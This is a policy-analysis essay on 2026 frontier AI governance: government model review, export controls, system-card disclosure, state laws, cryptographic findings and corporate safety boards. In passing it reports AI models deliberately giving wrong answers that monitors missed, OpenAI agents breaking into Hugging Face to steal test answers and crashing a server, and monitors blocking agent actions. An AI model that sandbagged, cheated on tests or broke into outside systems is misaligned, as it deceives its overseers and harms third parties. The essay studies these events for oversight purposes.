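According to people briefed on the framework and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it.

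Officials also asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Testing at that stage reveals more about what customers will get, but it is late to change the model's training, so the government can mostly influence the filters and the list of users.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap, since a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

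### Is it a licence by another name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. A licensing authority sets the standards a product must meet and decides when it can be sold. The think tank says the administration has been doing both, and also choosing the early users, without explicit authority from Congress.

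Its evidence is what happened after the order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. In July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for general release. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models. The think tank also fears that a president working in secret could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for reasons unrelated to safety.

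The US government did restrict Anthropic's models, but it did not order the company to withdraw them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew all the controls. According to DW, Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day, after being unavailable to the public for nearly three weeks.

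The legal basis was new. For years the department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. In the letter, the department seemed to assume it already had power over remote access, though a bill to give it that power was still in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

The technical basis for the controls is also open to doubt. The government acted after another US company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited by Mayer Brown. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and could get similar help from other public models, including GPT-5.5, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. If so, the controls removed one product but left much the same danger in others that were still available.

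A neutral tester could settle such a dispute by trying the method on both companies' models. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic says they worked very well even without the new filter. That would suggest the government overreacted, but CAISI has published nothing that would let anyone check Anthropic's claim.

The administration has a reasonable case too. The export controls rest on a separate law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini observes that the order's promise not to require licences doesn't mention them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls based on an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. That fits the view that the controls were a temporary response to a particular danger. Mayer Brown thinks the Commerce Department's concern about foreign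 military intelligence had a factual basis in the public record, although it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for approval it had good reason to think it needed. It is less clear whether the term still fitted when Astra came out in September, because its system card leaves open whether the government reviewed it. Companies may also have less obvious reasons to take part in government review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

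Both main critics accept that the government may need the power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". In June 2026 the government showed that it could stop a model within hours, but it had not yet published any standard for the model to meet.

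## Do companies tell the public and the state what their models can do?

With CAISI's reports on hold, Americans learn most of what they know about a new model's dangerous abilities from the company that sells it. Companies publish a good deal, including some unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, reported that its monitors missed most of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. But readers can't easily tell what a company has left out.

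### What publication is for

Customers choosing between products need results they can compare. Researchers need enough detail about a test to repeat it or find fault with it. For example, an outside reviewer objected that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to about $50 of output in a test of RNA design, which the reviewer could not have done without knowing the limit.

Defenders need to know what attackers will be able to do, preferably some months ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital that reads a general warning like this learns that it should hurry, but not which of its systems to repair first. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model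 or change the law sometimes need details that would be dangerous to publish.

No single document can do all of this. A system card mostly serves customers and researchers, while defenders and officials often need more specific information, shared privately.

### The same question in two system cards

A good disclosure states the ability, the test, the result, how sure the company is, and what it didn't test. In their cards for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, published two days apart, Anthropic and OpenAI both try to answer whether the model could help someone with limited training make a biological weapon.

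OpenAI's description of its laboratory troubleshooting test is easier to challenge than Anthropic's description of its two long virology tasks. OpenAI's card explains how the company set the threshold, so a reader who thinks twelve experts are too few can object. On one of Anthropic's tasks, the model scored barely above the level the company counts as notable, so the meaning of the result depends heavily on why Anthropic chose that level.

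Both companies were fairly open about their doubts. Anthropic published its chemistry experts' conflicting ratings rather than just an average, which would have hidden the disagreement. OpenAI published its scores with and without credit for refusals, and accepted that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

Cards are much harder to compare on whether a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the model does not reach the High level for AI self-improvement on a scale that OpenAI wrote. Anthropic has given numbers instead. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for a Haiku model, from its line of smaller models, estimated about 1.7 times.

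METR studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Both of Anthropic's figures fall inside that range, so the differences between the three estimates mean little. A reader who saw only one number from a card would not know how uncertain such estimates are.

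Cards also differ greatly in length. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page card on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI published far fewer words and benchmarks, as thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. A bad result can be easy to miss in a long card, but the length still gives critics more to work with, and they don't all have to read every page.

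### How complete the published record is

The broadest evidence comes from an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people get and use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic.

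The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one.

The fall partly reflects a change in method. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as xAI. The added companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5, but the new criteria might explain some of those losses. There are a few clear cases of growing secrecy. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but didn't in 2025.

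The total score is also a poor guide to whether companies disclose their models' dangerous abilities. Only 14 of the 100 indicators fall under capabilities, risks or safeguards, so a company could score 86 without telling anyone what its model can do. On those topics, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model that has seen the questions may be remembering the answers.

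Studies of individual documents support this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while several categories important to safety appeared in fewer than half. Many of these models are presumably too weak to be dangerous, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier developers. Researchers have long complained about poor reporting. *EvalCards* (2025) collected 68 papers, going back to 2018, on faults in how developers report evaluations and how to fix them.

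A complete report can still describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a score for how fully a developer has documented an evaluation, and warns that companies may present a high score as proof that the evaluation was good, which it calls "safetywashing". Any index that counts disclosures, including the transparency index, has this weakness.

Some companies have published model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. These delays were short, but many customers had started using the models before the cards appeared. OpenAI's reason is perhaps more troubling than the delays, because it lets the company decide which of its models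 need a card.

### Reasons to say too little or too much

Companies worry that disclosure helps their rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on training progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

Anthropic was less willing to take that risk with METR's study of its research. It let METR's staff see an unprecedented amount of internal data, but under their agreement it could remove any non-public information from the published version. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI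 developers.

That reason is plausible. Competitors would want information about how to speed up AI research, and spreading it could make the race faster. But the public had to take METR's word for an extremely important conclusion, as METR pointed out. The agreement did let METR publish its overall conclusions freely and reveal that it had relied on evidence it couldn't show. Every agreement with an outside evaluator should include at least those two rights.

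Publishing also creates legal risks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI law, citing OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour by models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project found no sign of these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as having that ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report.

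OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a company shouldn't be able to decide what its promise means in the same document that announces the model. A law that holds companies to their own commitments also gives them a reason to write those commitments vaguely. If a company had published only general principles, the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to quote.

Investors and publicity can push companies the other way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 for possibly record-breaking share offerings, and had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. That month, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, which could impress investors as well as alarm officials.

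There is less evidence that companies have exaggerated what their models can do. UK AISI's tests largely confirmed what Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview. When Anthropic published new results on cryptography in November 2026, it stressed that they had no practical consequences for current security systems. Silence seems to be the more serious problem, partly because outsiders with access to a model can test a company's claims about it but can't test an ability they haven't heard of.

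### How disclosure became a legal duty

California first considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a shutdown switch, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

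The result was California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It leaves companies to manage their own risks but requires them to publish how they do so. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act had already imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to meet them.

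| | Who must comply | What they publish | What they give officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
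| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | A safety framework and transparency reports | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; audits for the large ones | A safety framework and transparency reports | Serious incidents; large developers also need an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For the strictest duties, developers of models above 10^25 operations | Summaries of safety documents, where these help to reduce serious risks | A full safety framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents |

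The American laws rely more on the public to read what companies disclose, while the European Code relies more on officials. Companies can be franker under the Code because rivals won't see their filings, but this approach works only if the officials are skilled enough to notice weak arguments. GovAI, a research institute, notes that companies that sign the Code also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave. Signatories scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, but that may be because companies that were already more open were readier to sign.

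These laws apply far beyond the places that passed them. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three American ones cover any developer whose models people in the state can use. That includes practically every major developer. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it contained the first American requirement for outside audits.

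California's penalties are small for companies of this size. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier invented example, a fine had to average more than $195 million to make a company run a test that would delay its product. A $1 million fine may make a company publish a document it has already written, but it won't make one delay a launch to run a test that might reveal a problem. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a significant amount even for the largest companies.

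SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company and to send that summary to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Earlier disclosure mostly missed internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic both give staff access to models before releasing them to the public, so officials should now learn something about the risks at that stage.

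The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) finds that once-hypothetical risks are now serious and documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step, but recommends that California develop better organisations for testing and assessment, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The paper's 13 authors have inside knowledge of the subject, but some are also close to the parties involved. One has since moved to the state office that receives the companies' filings, and another to Anthropic.

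An accident in the summer of 2026 shows why incident reporting needs work. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers, but nobody was hurt. According to National Law Review, the law defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Unless the models' behaviour counted as deception, OpenAI apparently had no duty under this law to report one of the most important AI accidents of the year.

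OpenAI has since asked California to close this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Its change of position makes commercial sense because it will have to do this monitoring anyway after its own accidents, and a law would make its competitors pay for it too.

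AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument seems right for how companies test their models but less convincing for what they must report, because a legislature could have listed break-ins at other companies as reportable without knowing anything about the next generation of models.

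### Which measures of progress are informative

The three American laws identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Developers can calculate this number before they finish training, and it once tracked ability fairly well. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, questioned this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

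This is a serious problem for the laws. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model, so a model below the threshold would seem to be exempt, however good it is at hacking. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If algorithms keep improving this quickly, those numbers may be too high or may leave out some of the most dangerous models.

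California can't easily correct the definition. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover more of the models that Kaplan describes, but also more harmless ones. A better rule might cover any model that exceeds a compute threshold or matches an already covered model on standard tests.

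In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the newest models more than 45%. OpenAI associates the latest of these seemingly small gains with the sudden growth of its models' abilities in hacking and mathematics.

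Perplexity stays useful as models improve, whereas models eventually get nearly full marks on most benchmarks. But companies split text into tokens differently and use different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An official who watched only perplexity would have missed the arrival of models that reason at length. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a hospital can't use it to decide what to protect.

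Anthropic's measures describe the company's own operations more than what its model can do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and has taken some part in more than 90% of it. The company examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents, and its monitors blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or one in every 47,000. During one week in July, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

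The first figure could warn officials early that humans are losing control of the research, provided that Anthropic keeps measuring it the same way. The second is hard to interpret, because a low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior. The safety figure is useful because computing power remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a single week chosen by the company is weak evidence, so a regulator could ask every developer for the same figure over a full year.

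Officials can use these measures to judge how fast AI is advancing and when to ask for new tests, but the measures can't replace tests of particular abilities. An official deciding whether a model needs stricter biology filters, for example, still has to know how well it does in biology.

### When a company should hold something back

Some discoveries are dangerous to publish because a full description would also serve as instructions for misuse. A company that finds a security flaw can tell everyone, tell officials, or tell only the people able to repair it, and it can give each group different details. In 2026 AI companies made several discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, and these required different choices about whom to tell and how much.

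In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) revealed an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day from the US government's competition for new standards. Publishing the attack was clearly right here, because it affected no system in use and came before anyone had to depend on HAWK.

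Ordinary software flaws need to be handled more privately. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, in which companies and public bodies used the model to look for flaws in important software. ITWeb reports that the programme grew to about 200 organisations and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Publishing a list of those flaws early would have helped attackers more than users, who usually can't repair the software themselves.

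In November, Anthropic had new results on lattice cryptography, which underlies two of the new standards for resisting quantum computers. It showed them privately to several cryptographers before publishing (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*), but rumours of a devastating breakthrough still spread. When Anthropic published on 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of respected cryptographers, explained the same day that the attack would take more computation than known methods. A credible correction was ready because of the private review, although the review didn't prevent a panic.

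The most sensitive case came out days later, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new cryptographic standards did not share the weaknesses. They did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. On 2 December US security agencies had urged government and industry to move quickly to the new standards, and the next day Google and Mozilla had announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used older method, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

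In this case, almost everyone who runs a computer system has to change their own software to repair the flaw, because no single supplier can fix the underlying mathematics. The companies therefore had to tell the public to move to the new standards while keeping the method of attack secret. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Moving early is costly, so the plan is better evidence that they take the problem seriously than anything in the statement.

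The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency did not immediately respond to questions, and the companies seemed to be continuing the research. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

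Goldwasser's argument strongly supports continuing the research. If a hostile government could find the same weakness, it is better for defenders to find it first. The argument gives less support to publishing the methods, because keeping them secret for even a year would give banks and hospitals time to change their systems. The companies' decision to continue the research but withhold the methods is consistent with both points.

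Secrecy does leave the public little to check. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they haven't said when they found them. The agency that advises on disclosure also breaks codes, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unfixed. People outside the United States rely on the same cryptography and have no say in the agency's decisions. A standing group of independent cryptographers from several countries could receive the details of a weakness, publicly confirm how serious it is, and set a date for publishing the details. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did much of this for the lattice papers, but it could assess them only because Anthropic had decided to publish them.

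## Do internal ethics boards change what companies do?

Companies themselves make most decisions about what to release and what to disclose. Many technology companies have set up boards so that sales aren't the only consideration. Some can only advise, while others can halt a product or elect the company's directors.

### From advice to control

Microsoft's Aether Committee advises the company's leaders on AI and has working groups on subjects such as bias and reliability. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether work on a model should go ahead and on what conditions, and its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Employees on such committees hear about projects early and know whom to ask. But managers can ignore their advice, close the committee or dismiss its members.

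Staff committees sometimes affect company decisions. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), an earlier committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of Aether, its internal AI ethics committee. He named no customers, so outsiders can't tell how much money was involved or whether Microsoft would have dropped the sales anyway.

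Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, recruited outsiders to advise them. Outsiders can resign in public without losing their livelihoods, which gives them some influence that employees lack.

Meta went further and agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no end date, and the company then set a two-year term. The board has real power over these content decisions, but it doesn't decide which AI models Meta trains or releases.

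At OpenAI and Anthropic, similar bodies have power over the company itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Both still existed in late 2026 and had more power than when they began. Google's outside council and Axon's original board no longer exist. It is harder to tell how active the staff committees are, because a company can let one lapse without announcing it.

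### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues identify five choices that a company makes when it designs a board: its duties, legal form, members, decision rules and resources.

A board might advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks or protect whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think releases are among the most important points at which to intervene. But they warn that an extra reviewer can make a company less careful. Other teams may look less hard for problems if they expect the board to find them, and a part-time board may only have time for a quick check.

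An ethics board's legal form affects what it knows and whether it can make the company act on its advice. A committee of employees gets information easily but depends on management. A separate organisation is more independent, and a company can bind itself to one by contract or by giving it special shares. Shares usually bind the company more strongly, because a court will often only order compensation for a broken contract, while an ethics board whose shares let it elect directors can change who runs the company.

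Existing boards have had between 5 and 22 members. Together, the members need technical, legal and ethical expertise, and enough standing for executives to take them seriously. They also need protection from dismissal, because a member whom the company can remove for an unwelcome decision isn't independent.

An ethics board's decision rules determine whether its decisions bind the company, what majority they need, and who can call a meeting. A board that meets only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency.

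A board's resources include money, staff and information. A company may leave out bad news or bury it in a long document, so a board does better if it can question employees and hire its own experts. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish members for a ruling by cutting their budget.

### Two companies ask outsiders for advice

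In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. Its eight members were to meet four times a year without pay, and Google's engineers could ignore their recommendations.

Two appointments drew immediate objections. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against James, mainly because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

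Google's ATEAC failed because of its membership. A separate committee with time to vet candidates, like the one Meta used for its Oversight Board, might have prevented this. But even with better members, the council would have had no power. Google announced the members and then closed the council, and no product decision changed.

Axon's board lasted much longer and at first did better. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, and held two formal meetings a year. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, did research for the board and drafted its reports. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. The company gave up a feature it could have sold, and the board's reasons were public.

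Axon then went against the board on armed drones. In the spring of 2022, a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, without consulting the board about the plan. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project just before they made their resignations public.

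The board failed because its rules did not require Axon to bring it new products or follow its advice. Members influenced Axon's decision mainly by leaving, which they could do only once. Later that year, Axon created a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Even the earlier success didn't last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The technology had improved since 2019, so the change may be defensible, but the board that had objected was no longer there to judge it.

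### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had about as much formal power as a board can have. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, its directors had no duty to increase profits, and no shareholder could overrule them.

Altman was back within five days. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the pressure to reinstate him came from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, from venture capitalists and from OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

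This episode is weak evidence that money will always defeat a safety board, though critics often cite it as proof. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the board never told employees about a specific danger that might have persuaded them to accept the decision.

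The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Its legal form was strong, but it knew too little, explained too little, and depended on employees who would lose money if the company collapsed.

Dismissing a chief executive is also an extreme way to control risk. Employees who would revolt over that might well accept a two-week delay to one product.

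### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI next gave directors the more modest power to delay releases. In 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations. That September it replaced the committee with one that had this power and did not include Altman, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

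The committee gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to the change, and both used that power to set terms.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main rules for OpenAI's safety oversight. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the information regularly given to directors. The committee can halt a model's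 release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The Attorney General gets a copy of the contract, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about the memorandum.

These terms make the committee much stronger than Axon's board or ATEAC. It has a legal right to be involved, and the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. But the nonprofit's board can apparently still reduce the committee's powers. The California agreement gives the Attorney General a right to advance notice of any material change, but doesn't mention a right to block it.

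The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have mixed loyalties. Only two of the 11 serve on the nonprofit's board alone, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners critical of the company. The other nine also help run the business whose products they may have to stop. The nonprofit owned about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A delay that lowers the share price would therefore reduce the value of the nonprofit's stake.

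Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be featured on its website. None of this shows that anyone has put money before safety, but a director with these ties will find it harder to insist on a costly delay.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee has changed anything is Kolter's testimony that it formally requested two delays and that nobody resisted. Kolter has an interest in making the committee look effective, but gave this testimony under oath in a lawsuit against the company, which makes it better evidence than a press release. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

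OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after concerns among its researchers, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, and the company's head of safety systems explained the decision to the press. Neither that article nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee, so the decision can't be credited to it on this evidence. Staff who can stop a model themselves may make a board veto unnecessary, though they can lose that influence when managers change.

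The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for the committee, and its role there is unknown. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the hacking test that later led to the attack, but advised that the company didn't have to stop the test. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

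A committee that reviews models shortly before release would easily miss such a problem, since OpenAI never meant to release one of the models involved. The committee's written mandate covers development as well as release, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI must provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is enough. So the nonprofit could insist on dedicated staff for the committee.

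Stix and colleagues recommend a separate board to oversee how a developer uses its own most advanced models, with a technical team that monitors those models every day. This division seems sensible because the team could notice strange activity within hours and the board could decide whether to stop the work.

OpenAI added expertise to the committee in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback and was once a trustee of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Someone who wrote that publicly is unlikely to have been appointed just for show, but one expert can't do the work of a whole staff.

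The committee also depends on employees being willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then appealed to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and argue that they worked with outside experts within the company's norms at the time. They worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

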